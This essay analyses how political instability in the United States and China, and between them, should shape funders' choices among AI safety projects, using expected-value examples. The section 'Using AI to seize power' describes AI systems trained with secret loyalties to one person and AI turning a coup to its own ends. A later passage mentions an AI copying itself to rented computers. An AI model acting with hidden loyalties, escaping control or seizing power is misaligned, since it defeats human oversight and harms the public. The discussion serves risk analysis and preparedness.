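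Even if humanity would "very probably be fine", the added risk could still be worth reducing. Suppose a severe collapse has a 2% chance of happening within 50 years and would raise the chance of existential catastrophe from 10% to 15%. Humanity would avoid catastrophe in 85% of such collapses, but the possibility of collapse would still add 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 percentage points, to total risk. Manheim's argument also depends on having decades to adjust. If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, other countries may not have time to take over America's role in making it safe.

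Another commenter, Kyle Bogosian, thought the risk of collapse was a distraction. He argued that reforms such as better voting systems would have larger benefits for ordinary politics and would also reduce the risk of dictatorship. Almost anything that makes American politics healthier also makes collapse less likely, so he saw little need to think about collapse separately. This is a good argument about which political reforms to support, but it does not cover preparations that matter only in a crisis, such as deciding who would guard a laboratory's most capable models if two rival governments claimed authority over it.

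### Where the 4% figure comes from

*Destabilization of the United States* (2024), an extended version of a 2022 essay, makes a much more alarming case. In the subtitle, the author asks whether American destabilisation is the top risk factor that effective altruists neglect. The author estimates a 60% chance that the country will fall into civil conflict or authoritarian rule within ten years, or at least pass the point of no return, and considers 15% the lowest reasonable estimate.

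The author expects an authoritarian government to develop AI recklessly to suppress its opponents, and to listen less to experts who warn about safety. A civil conflict could also cut off supplies to San Francisco, where many AI companies are based. But the author thinks the effect on climate change would matter most.

The essay also places the United States in a category of countries with a 4% annual risk of civil conflict. The figure comes from Barbara Walter, a political scientist who served on the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force. In a 2022 talk summarised by the National Press Foundation, Walter said that countries with both anocracy and factionalism have a 4% chance of civil war each year. Anocracy is a form of government between full democracy and full autocracy, and factionalism is when people form parties around race, religion or ethnicity instead of ideas.

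Walter added that the task force did not study the United States. She drew the connection herself, having noticed both features emerging there since 2016. The 4% is an average for a class of countries, so it applies to the United States only if the country belongs in that class.

If the annual risk stayed at 4%, the chance of at least one civil war in ten years would be 34% (1 − 0.96^10). Only this cumulative chance rises each year while the annual risk stays the same, though Walter told her audience that the risk "goes up by 4%" every year.

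### Does the rate fit a rich, old democracy?

In the task force's published results, a country's estimated risk depends heavily on how its government is classified. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* compares the odds of civil war (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) under different types of government. Partial democracies with factionalism had 28.5 times the odds of full autocracies, and full democracies had 1.73 times, so a factional partial democracy had about 16 times the odds of an otherwise similar full democracy. Countries at the 75th percentile for infant mortality had 4.19 times the odds of those at the 25th.

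The table applies these ratios to Walter's 4%, on the assumption that her figure describes a country with high infant mortality.

| Type of country | Civil war risk per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism, high infant mortality | 4% | 34% |
| Partial democracy with factionalism, low infant mortality | 1% | 9% |
| Full democracy, high infant mortality | 0.25% | 2.5% |
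| Full democracy, low infant mortality | 0.06% | 0.6% |

The United States has low infant mortality by world standards, so its ten-year risk would be about 9% if it is a factional partial democracy and 0.6% if it is a full democracy. Both figures are rough; for instance, the ratio for full democracies could plausibly be anywhere from 0.29 to 10.4. In 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance of an American civil war before 2031, which is between the two estimates.

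Walter classed the United States as an anocracy because of its score from the Polity Project, which rates countries from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). The score fell to +5 in 2020, one point below the threshold for a democracy, and returned to +8 in 2021, according to the Center for Systemic Peace, which runs the project. The economist and political scientist Chris Blattman distrusts the downgrade. His *Why I do not expect a civil war in America* (2022) points out that Polity gave the United States the same score as Somalia, while Hungary, a well-known case of democratic decline, kept a perfect 10.

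Blattman also objects to applying a global model, based mostly on much poorer states, to the United States at all. He says the task force's data only ever counted one advanced democracy as unstable, the United Kingdom during part of the conflict in Northern Ireland. *Destabilization of the United States* shares some of these doubts and relies more on an argument that growing polarisation will eventually lead to authoritarian rule or violence.

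Other research suggests that the risk of civil war is lower in rich countries. James Fearon and David Laitin found in 2003 that civil wars since 1945 were more likely in countries with poverty, political instability, rough terrain and large populations. Once they allowed for income, ethnically diverse countries were no more prone to civil war than others. The United States has a large population, but it can pay for effective police and intelligence services. According to Brookings' *Democracy and civil war* (2017), it is fairly clear that strong democracies have a low risk, but the evidence about governments between democracy and autocracy is less conclusive.

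Blattman argues that most groups that hate each other avoid prolonged violence because it is so destructive, and that American rebels would face an extremely powerful state. He also thinks the FBI is good at arresting the individuals responsible for an attack without punishing everyone around them. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, British forces arrested large numbers of people indiscriminately, which helped the insurgents recruit.

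This reassurance depends on how the government behaves. In 2022, Walter thought the United States was not moving closer to civil war, partly because the leader of the Oath Keepers, an armed group involved in the Capitol attack, was likely to go to prison. He went to prison, but President Trump commuted his sentence in January 2025 and pardoned about 1,500 other people charged or convicted over the attack. These decisions may have made political violence seem less risky to the president's supporters, though they are far from enough to start a civil war.

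### Losing democratic checks without a war

Blattman considers the quiet erosion of democracy a greater danger than insurrection, precisely because people so rarely rebel against it. The main democracy ratings all fell in 2025, as Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* (2026) reports, but by very different amounts:

| Rating | 2024 | 2025 | Fall |
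|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 24% |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 84 | 81 | 4% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0 to 10) | 7.85 | 7.65 | 3% |

V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, gave the United States its lowest democracy score since 1965. The country's rank fell from 20th to 51st in the world, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline "unprecedented"* (2026). V-Dem's measures of how far Congress and the courts limit the president reached their lowest levels in more than a century. Yet *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual report by Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), found elections largely unaffected so far.

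All these ratings rely on expert judgement, and the gap between V-Dem and the other two shows that experts disagree about how bad the decline is. Polity's rating is harsher still, with a score of 0 for the United States in January 2025 and a recorded drop of eight points. The task force counted a fall of six points or more within three years as a form of instability. By Polity's coding, the United States has already had the kind of breakdown that the task force's model was designed to predict, without a civil war. Pew Research Center left Polity out of its charts because the project lacks consistent funding and no longer updates its scores every year.

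Standard theories would not have predicted a large decline. Zhdanov and Korotayev (2022), in *Factors of Deconsolidation of a Liberal Democratic Regime*, note that the United States still had the wealth, effective government and democratic culture that should keep a democracy stable. They think the decline began with polarisation among politicians, but leave open what caused the polarisation. If they are right, wealth may protect a country against civil war better than it protects the limits on its leaders' power. Those limits matter for AI because Congress, the courts and independent officials would have to stop a president or a company from misusing AI.

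### Using AI to seize power

Anyone who wants to seize power by force needs help from many other people, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev failed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. They describe three ways in which it could help a small group:

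- *Open loyalty to one leader.* A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that put the leader's orders above the law.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone at an AI company could train systems to serve that person while appearing to serve everyone. The systems might reveal their loyalty only after the government and the army had come to depend on them.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

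Suppose a coup needs the support of ten military units, and each has an independent 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace seven of the units, only the three human units can refuse, and the chance of success rises to 51%. Real units do not decide independently, because officers tend to join the side they expect to win. But AI could also help the plotters look likely to win.

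A political crisis could make each of these routes easier. After a disputed election, two people might both claim to be commander-in-chief, and an AI system trained to follow lawful orders would have to determine whose orders were lawful. A president might use emergency powers to deploy military AI before anyone had tested it for secret loyalties, or dismiss the officials who would have insisted on testing. Executives who feared that one faction would seize their company might offer their AI to the other.

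Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards such as training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking systems for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best AI. Most of these need an independent enforcer. If the president already controls the regulator and ignores the courts, a rule against building personally loyal AI may not protect anyone. A crisis could also help if it made people more suspicious of AI in the army and slowed its adoption.

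An attempted coup could also make loss of control more likely. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, it could then take power for itself.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup, as Rose Hadshar described in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. If AI did nearly all valuable work, governments would depend less on taxes from workers, and strikes would lose their force. Elections could continue while the owners of AI systems influenced which candidates parties chose and what information voters saw. People might accept this because the state paid them generously.

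Almost everyone would lose influence in such a world, so most people would have a reason to prevent it. Hadshar accepts that this is the strongest objection to her view, but thinks people might not notice in time or might be busy with other emergencies. She also says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its late-2025 level. No government has yet replaced most of its soldiers or civil servants with AI. For now, the erosion of democratic checks matters mainly because it could leave weaker institutions in place when governments become able to do this.

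### When policy changes with the government

An ordinary election can also undo AI safety policy. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety tests on his first day back in office in January 2025. In May, his administration withdrew a Biden rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries, two days before companies had to comply. The administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April, then agreed in July to allow sales again.

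The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, the main federal body for AI safety, to test advanced models. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness. It could still test models under voluntary agreements with companies.

State governments filled part of the gap. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In September, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Trump responded in December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

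In early 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. O'Keefe had imagined that a collapse might leave AI companies more open to coercion, but this pressure came under an elected government, while courts could still hear the company's case.

Changing policy after an election is a normal part of democracy, and many supporters of these changes believed Biden's rules would slow American companies and help China. But sudden reversals give companies less reason to build a safety team around a rule that may disappear in two years, and experienced staff may leave an agency whose purpose keeps changing. Executive orders are especially fragile because the next president can cancel them without Congress's approval.

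Foreign governments face the same uncertainty. The AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 are not a treaty, so a later president could drop them as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order. But this flexibility can also help, because it let Trump agree to the channel without waiting for Congress, even though he had shown little interest in international rules on AI.

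### Political risk inside China

China's leaders have more direct power over their country's AI companies than American presidents have over theirs, so a leadership struggle could change Chinese AI policy quickly. Succession is the most obvious possible cause, since Xi Jinping is 73 and has no clear successor. He had the two-term limit on the presidency removed in 2018. A successor might emerge at the next Communist Party congress, which is due in 2027.

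In 2021, the China specialists Richard McGregor and Jude Blanchette set out four possibilities: Xi could retire in 2022, plan a later handover, be challenged by rivals, or die or fall seriously ill without warning. Only the first is now ruled out. A challenge would be hard to organise. By early 2026, Xi had removed or put under investigation five of the six generals who joined him in 2022 on the commission that runs the armed forces. This leaves fewer people able to plot against him, but also fewer with the authority to manage a transition if he died suddenly.

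Evidence from other countries suggests that the regime would probably survive his death. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime outlasted the leader in 92% of cases. The task force's model also classifies China as a full autocracy, one of the two most stable types of government. Partial autocracies had about six times the odds of instability, so the risk could rise if rival leaders began to open up the political system.

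However, a regime can survive while its leaders fight each other. In 1976, within a month of Mao Zedong's death, his successors arrested his widow and three of her allies. A similar struggle today could lead rival factions to compete for control of AI laboratories and surveillance systems. It could also leave nobody willing to take responsibility in an emergency. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If officials declined a call during an AI accident, the new incident channel would be of little use.

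China's economic trouble is easier to observe than its elite politics, though the effects are hard to predict. Property prices and construction have slumped since 2021, many local governments are deep in debt, and the population has been shrinking since 2022. Official youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The government then stopped publishing the figure for several months and resumed with a new method of calculation. A weaker economy could leave less money for chips and data centres. It could also lead officials to rush AI into use, because they need new sources of growth and want to detect unrest early.

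The evidence on how a Chinese crisis would affect AI is much weaker than the evidence on whether the regime would survive one. China has changed its top leader only a few times since 1949, never while it had advanced AI, and outsiders see little of how its leaders make decisions. A crisis might slow Chinese AI and ease American fears of falling behind. It might equally convince American officials that they had a brief chance to secure a permanent lead, making them less willing to slow down.

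## How should a forecast of instability change the choice between projects?

A forecast of instability should change which projects a funder chooses only if instability affects the marginal value of some projects more than others. A project's marginal value is the reduction in risk from one more unit of money or work. If a great power war would halve the marginal value of every AI safety project, the best project in peacetime would still be the best in wartime, so a forecast of war would give no reason to switch.

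### Danger and usefulness

Instability can make AI more dangerous and still make an AI safety project less valuable, because the project may remove a smaller share of the risk. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% in a stable world and 20% in an unstable one. A project that helps governments check each other's compliance with an AI treaty might remove a twentieth of the risk in the stable world, or 0.5 percentage points. In the unstable world, where governments refuse to admit inspectors, it might remove one four-hundredth of the risk, or 0.05 percentage points, which is a tenth as much.

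Greater danger makes a project more valuable if the project removes the same share of the risk in both worlds. A safety test that prevented 2% of catastrophes would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points in the stable world and 0.4 in the unstable one.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on planning for different arrival dates of advanced AI, separates the probability of a scenario from the "leverage" of work in it, meaning the work's expected impact if that scenario happens. A funder needs both, because the expected value of planning for a scenario multiplies one by the other. If a scenario has a 10% chance and a project would cut risk by 2 percentage points in it, planning for it is worth 0.2 of a point. If another scenario has a 90% chance but the best project would cut risk by only 0.1 of a point in it, planning for that one is worth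 0.09 of a point.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects, which cost the same. With invented numbers, they reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Project | Stable world | Unstable world |
|---|---|---|
| International verification | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Technical safety research | 0.30 | 0.25 |

If *p* is the probability of the unstable world, the expected reductions are

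*verification = 0.50 × (1 − p) + 0.05 × p*

*technical research = 0.30 × (1 − p) + 0.25 × p*

| Chance of instability | Verification | Technical research | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.29 | Verification |
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.28 | Verification |
| 50% | 0.275 | 0.275 | Tie |
| 60% | 0.23 | 0.27 | Technical research |

If the forecast probability of instability rises from 20% to 40%, the verification project loses more than a fifth of its value but is still the better choice. A rise to 60% would change the decision. The funder can therefore ignore a disagreement between forecasts of 10% and 35%, but not one between 40% and 60%.

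A funder can find the tie without trying different values of *p*. Let *a* be the advantage of verification in the stable world and *b* the advantage of technical research in the unstable one. Then

*chance of instability at which the projects tie = a ÷ (a + b)*

Both advantages are 0.20 here, so the tie is at 50%. If verification were worth 0.15 in the unstable world instead of 0.05, *b* would fall to 0.10 and the tie would move to 67%. A modest change in the estimate of what the project can achieve in the unstable world would therefore matter as much as a large change in the forecast. Funders can usually get better information about the project than about the forecast, because they can ask the people who would do the work.

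The two worlds also need exact definitions. For a verification project, the unstable world might be one in which either the United States or China refuses to discuss inspections before 2029. A rise in the number of armed conflicts worldwide is almost no evidence about whether either country will refuse.

### What is a better forecast worth?

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from answering a question first. *Beyond expected values* (2023), a paper on environmental decisions, defines the expected value of perfect information as the difference between acting under certainty and acting under uncertainty:

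*value of perfect information = expected result if the decision-maker will know the truth before choosing − expected result of the best choice now*

A funder who knew whether instability was coming would choose technical research if it was and verification if it wasn't. With a 40% chance of instability, the expected result would be 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.40 points. The best choice without that knowledge gives 0.32 points, so knowing would add 0.08. If the project costs $10 million and the funder could buy further risk reduction at the same price per point, that gain is worth about $2.5 million.

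Perfect information would be worth most, 0.10, when the two projects look equally good. It would be worth 0.04 if the chance of instability were 20%, and nothing to someone who is already certain. *Value of Information* (2017), a paper on health research, points out that the value of perfect information is also an upper limit on what any real study can be worth.

Real studies are worth much less. Suppose a forecasting team identifies the coming world correctly 70% of the time, whichever world it is. Starting from 40%, there is a 28% chance that the team correctly warns of instability (0.4 × 0.7) and an 18% chance that it gives a false alarm (0.6 × 0.3). Switching to technical research gains 0.20 after a correct warning and loses 0.20 after a false one, so the forecast is worth

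*0.28 × 0.20 − 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.02 points*

This is a quarter of the value of perfect information. For a funder who initially puts the chance of instability at 20%, the same forecast is worth nothing, because a warning would raise that estimate only to 37% and the funder would still choose verification.

Waiting for the study can also lose more than its answer would gain. If the delay reduced the verification project's effect by a tenth, the funder would lose 0.032 points to gain 0.02. The funder should start the project without waiting and, if it commissions the study at all, do so at the same time.

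### When to divide the money

If each project's effect grows in proportion to its funding, splitting the money lowers the expected reduction in risk. At a 40% chance of instability, an even split gives an expected reduction of 0.30 points, compared with 0.32 for verification alone. The split does narrow the range of outcomes. It gives 0.40 points in the stable world and 0.15 in the unstable one, while verification alone gives 0.50 and 0.05. But a funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk has no reason to split the money for the sake of a narrower range.

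Dividing the money makes sense when the first part of a budget achieves more than the rest. This is common, because the best researchers join first and the easiest problems come first. Suppose half the money buys 60% of a project's effect. The split then gives 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.28, or 0.36 points, which is more than either project would achieve with the whole budget. An even split is the best option whenever the chance of instability is between about 13% and 72%, so the funder needs only a rough forecast. The calculation assumes that the two projects prevent different catastrophes. If they would often prevent the same one, the split is worth less.

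A second reason to keep some money in the weaker project is that specialists who lose their jobs find other work, and a funder may not be able to rebuild the team when conditions change.

A small donor should apply this reasoning to the whole field. If larger funders already support plenty of technical research, someone with $50,000 can put all of it into verification and leave the field better balanced.

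### Short timelines and the chance of war

The right forecast also depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose the chance of a great power war is 1.5% a year. The chance of at least one war is then

*over four years: 1 − 0.985^4 = 6%*

*over thirty years: 1 − 0.985^30 = 36%*

If very powerful AI is four years away, a war will probably not come first. Suppose war would reduce the value of the verification project from 0.50 to 0.05. A 6% chance of war within four years then lowers the project's expected value by about 0.03. If present hostility between governments has already halved the project's value, that is a reduction of 0.25, about nine times as much. Someone with a short AI timeline should therefore care more about whether American and Chinese officials can work together now than about the chance of a war in the 2040s. Over thirty years, the possibility of war lowers the project's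 expected value by 0.16, so it deserves much more attention on a long timeline.

The annual risk may not stay constant. Forethought suggests that great power conflict may be especially likely just before superintelligence, and that the risk might then fall, either because one country became dominant or because AI helped rivals reach a settlement. If the annual risk rose to 5% for the four years before superintelligence, the chance of war over those years would be 19%.

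Recent evidence favours short timelines. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that judgement.

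METR's tests of public models gave similar results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that abilities relevant to speeding up AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

Because of the investigation at Anthropic, forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They mean roughly AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it couldn't have both. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4%.

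A forecast that changes so quickly could change again. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in everyday work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against both plans that would not be ready by then and plans that would fail if AI took longer.

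A funder should estimate the value of each project separately for each AI timeline, then weight the results by how likely each timeline is. Using one average risk of war for all timelines would be a mistake. If AI is equally likely to arrive in four years or thirty, the average chance that a war comes first is 21%, which is far too high for the short timeline and far too low for the long one.

Projects can also change when very powerful AI arrives. If a treaty delayed it from four years away to fourteen, the chance of a war before it arrived would rise from 6% to 19%. The extra time could still be well worth having, but the treaty would need to last through a longer period of political risk.

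Forethought adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it protects would be better. It roughly estimates that the future would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than if it did by 2027, mainly because a very fast transition could concentrate power in a few hands. At the top of that range, someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 point on the slower timeline would have to cut it by more than 1.5 points on the faster one to do more good there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may well be able to do this, because they can start at once, while funders probably have more leverage on medium timelines, which give them time to spend large sums well.

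### What each kind of project depends on

The table gives rough judgements of how instability would change the marginal value of common kinds of project. "Breakdown" means the loss of constitutional rule in the country where the work takes place.

| Kind of project | Hostility without war | Great power war | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment research | Slightly lower | Lower | Lower |
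| Evaluations and safety institutes | Slightly lower | Lower | Much lower |
| Domestic regulation | Lower | Much lower | Much lower |
| Treaties and verification | Much lower | Near zero during the war | Much lower |
| Chip controls | Higher | Unclear | Lower |
| Laboratory security | Higher | Higher | Unclear |
| Biosecurity | Slightly lower | Unclear | Lower |
| Nuclear risk reduction | Unclear | Unclear | Higher for securing weapons |
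| Food and shelter after a catastrophe | Higher | Higher if ready in time | Slightly lower |

*Technical alignment research* tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It does not require a rival government's permission, and its results can help whoever builds the AI. However, researchers need computing power, access to advanced models and developers who will use their findings. Developers in a race might ignore a method that doubled the cost of running a system, so methods that add little to that cost are a safer choice if relations are likely to worsen.

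*Evaluations and safety institutes* depend on access to AI systems, which can be fragile, and on someone with the power to act on the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could disclose this. An Anthropic co-founder said publishing the details might help other developers go faster. Governments and companies would have even more reason for secrecy if they expected a war.

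*Domestic regulation* needs a legislature that can pass laws and courts that will enforce them. Foreign rivalry can weaken regulation even while both still work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) thought that lawmakers in both the United States and China were retreating from ambitious AI rules for fear of falling behind. Under this pressure, a rule that also serves national security, such as a duty to protect models from theft, is more likely to survive than one that mainly slows developers down.

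*Treaties and verification* depend most on relations between governments, but some parts of the work are less exposed than others. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs;
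- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence gathering.

The last three need relatively little preparation, and a country can gather intelligence without its rival's consent. It is unclear how well they would work, since a government might let only a few people know about a violation. The first three could give stronger evidence, but a determined government could probably evade them until engineers solve several problems. Researchers can work on those problems while governments are hostile, so that the tools are ready if relations improve.

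Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technical solutions that are not yet feasible. Inspections would therefore help on a short timeline, but they would make an agreement more dependent on trust, because a government would have to let foreign inspectors into some of its most sensitive buildings.

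Relations between the US and China showed signs of both stability and instability in November 2026. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in foreign data centres. Four days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The leaders seem willing to make promises that they can't yet check, which is a reason to fund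 work on verification despite the rivalry.

*Chip controls* gain political support when relations are bad, but they need cooperation from allies and become less effective as the target builds its own industry. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, as Chinese companies try to develop their own supply. He thought those companies were probably many years behind. Controls can also reduce the value of other projects by making instability more likely. In the worked example, if they raised the chance of instability from 40% to 50%, the verification project would lose 0.045 points, which a funder should subtract from whatever the controls achieve.

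*Laboratory security* becomes more valuable when spies have more reason to steal AI models. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model. Security would be less useful in a domestic breakdown if the person misusing the AI already controlled the laboratory, because the guards and locks would protect that person.

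*Biosecurity* depends only partly on international cooperation. Governments can stockpile masks, improve ventilation and monitor sewage for new diseases by themselves, and these measures would also help in a natural pandemic. Sharing samples and warnings requires other countries to cooperate. A war could make the deliberate release of a pathogen more likely while cutting off imported medical supplies, so it is better to buy those supplies in advance.

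*Nuclear risk reduction* is more needed when relations between governments are bad, but a new treaty is then less likely. A government can still take some measures alone, such as checking its own warning systems for faults. In the discussion of his 2021 post on American collapse, Cullen O'Keefe singled out protecting nuclear weapons from domestic unrest as fairly tractable and possibly neglected. He guessed it might be about as cost-effective as most other nuclear security work, and David Manheim agreed with moderate confidence.

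*Food and shelter after a catastrophe* are useful only if the catastrophe happens, so their value rises almost in proportion to its probability. If emergency food production would prevent a permanent collapse in 1% of great power wars, it would reduce the risk of collapse by 0.06 percentage points over four years and 0.36 over thirty, using the same 1.5% annual risk of war. The work needs little help from a rival government. It would do much less against an AI trying to keep power, because the AI could attack the survivors too.

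### Preparing before the forecast is clear

If relations are likely to become less stable, it is better to start with the work that needs cooperation. Suppose relations are stable now but have a 40% chance of being unstable in two years, and a funder plans to support both projects in the worked example, one now and the other in two years. Funding verification first and technical research second gives 0.50 + 0.28 = 0.78 points. The opposite order gives 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62 points.

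This advantage disappears if later instability would undo the early work. If the verification project's value fell back to 0.05 as soon as relations broke down, starting with it would give only 0.60, slightly less than starting with technical research. So the early money should go to things that would last, such as tested equipment and trained inspectors, rather than a joint declaration, which is easier to abandon. Very short timelines can also reverse the order if the technical work would be useless in two years.

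O'Keefe suggested that large American effective altruism organisations could set up foreign branches, hold some assets outside the United States and keep reserves in several currencies. He recognised that immigration rules could make it hard to move staff.

These precautions have to be cheap to be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a breakdown that would stop an organisation's work for three years. The expected loss is then 3% of a year's work each year. A foreign office that raised the organisation's costs by 5% would not be worth it for this reason alone, even if it removed the whole loss. A plan that halved the loss and raised costs by 0.5% would be worthwhile. It might consist of copies of important data abroad, a registered foreign charity and an agreement about who takes over.

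Funds can be concentrated in an industry as well as a country. Forethought expects the AI safety community to be fairly rich if AI timelines are short, because the community has invested in AI companies. A war over Taiwan would probably reduce the value of those investments just as it increased the need for emergency spending. Funders who want to be able to pay for work in that situation should keep part of their money outside the AI industry.

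One response is to plan for particular crises. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the US government create a body to prepare for named situations, including an American pause in AI development, an adversary's threat of military action, the theft of a model and an attempt by insiders to seize power. The people building the AI would not run this body, because they might have an interest in playing down the danger.

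Such plans do not need an exact probability for each crisis. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose working out what a government would need to be able to do in many different situations. If an unreleased AI system copied itself to rented computers, for example, officials would need to know who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it had to shut the computers down. Britain ranked influenza first on its official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but its influenza plans did not cover spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19.

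Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They scored a government's abilities under several decision rules. A "no-regret" rule counts the situations in which an ability would help without causing serious harm. Another rule counts only those in which it would stop the crisis. The abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under the rule about stopping the crisis, however, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of situations, while containing an AI system already in use scored highest, at 32%.

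The results are tentative, because the team rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice. Even if joint action scores highly, a rival government may still refuse to take part. But the method could help a funder find preparations worth making whether the forecast is 20% or 60%.

A funder can decide in advance which political conditions would make it switch projects. Several AI companies have done something similar with "if-then commitments", under which a dangerous capability triggers a safety measure that the company has already specified. Because switching loses some work, the trigger should be set beyond the point where the two projects are equally good. If switching between the two projects in the worked example loses work worth 0.03 points, a funder supporting verification should switch only when the chance of instability rises above 57.5%, and switch back only when it falls below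 42.5%.

The indicator should measure something close to what the project needs. For verification, it could be whether the American and Chinese governments hold the scheduled meetings of their AI dialogue. A funder might decide to review its verification grants if the governments miss two meetings in a row, or to increase the grants if the governments agree on which incidents to report.

Mengesha and colleagues warn that people can block action by disputing where a threshold lies or whether events have crossed it. Writing down the data source, the review date and who will decide helps to prevent such disputes. The funder should also state what it will do if the threshold is crossed, in enough detail for staff to prepare. For example, "move a third of next year's verification money to technical research" is more useful to them than "reconsider our strategy".

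### Common mistakes

Funders can do worse by reacting to headlines. After a naval clash near Taiwan, a forecast might jump from 45% to 55% and return to 45% a month later. A funder who moved all the money both times would lose 0.06 points from switching and gain almost nothing. Funders can also overreact to good news. The November announcement about humans and military AI would justify a large increase in spending on verification only if it made inspections or a written agreement more likely.

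People forecasting AI timelines can also ignore gradual change and then react too strongly to one dramatic report. thezvi thinks many people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because AI companies had already described their internal progress, and that some are now overreacting. A funder who checks a fixed set of indicators every quarter is less likely to make these mistakes.

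A funder can choose the wrong project by counting the same risk twice. At a 40% chance of instability, the verification project's expected value is 0.32 points, which already allows for the possibility that governments stop cooperating. If an adviser multiplies this again by the 60% chance of a favourable political climate, the result is 0.19, below the 0.28 for technical research, and the funder switches to the worse project. It is also double counting to give technical research a bonus because an unstable world is more dangerous, since the estimate of 0.25 points already describes its effect in that world.

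*Assuming that instability can only hurt.* The example gives verification a value of 0.05 in an unstable world because hostile governments would not cooperate. But a severe shock can also push governments to cooperate, as the Cuban missile crisis may have done and as Baker and colleagues think the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. Suppose there is a 20% chance that instability would frighten governments into an AI agreement, and verification would then be worth 0.80 points because the tools were ready. Its average value in the unstable world becomes

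*0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20 points*

The two projects are now equally good at an 80% chance of instability instead of 50%, so a forecast of 60% is no longer a reason to switch. If the chance of a cooperative response were 30%, verification would be the better choice whatever the chance of instability.

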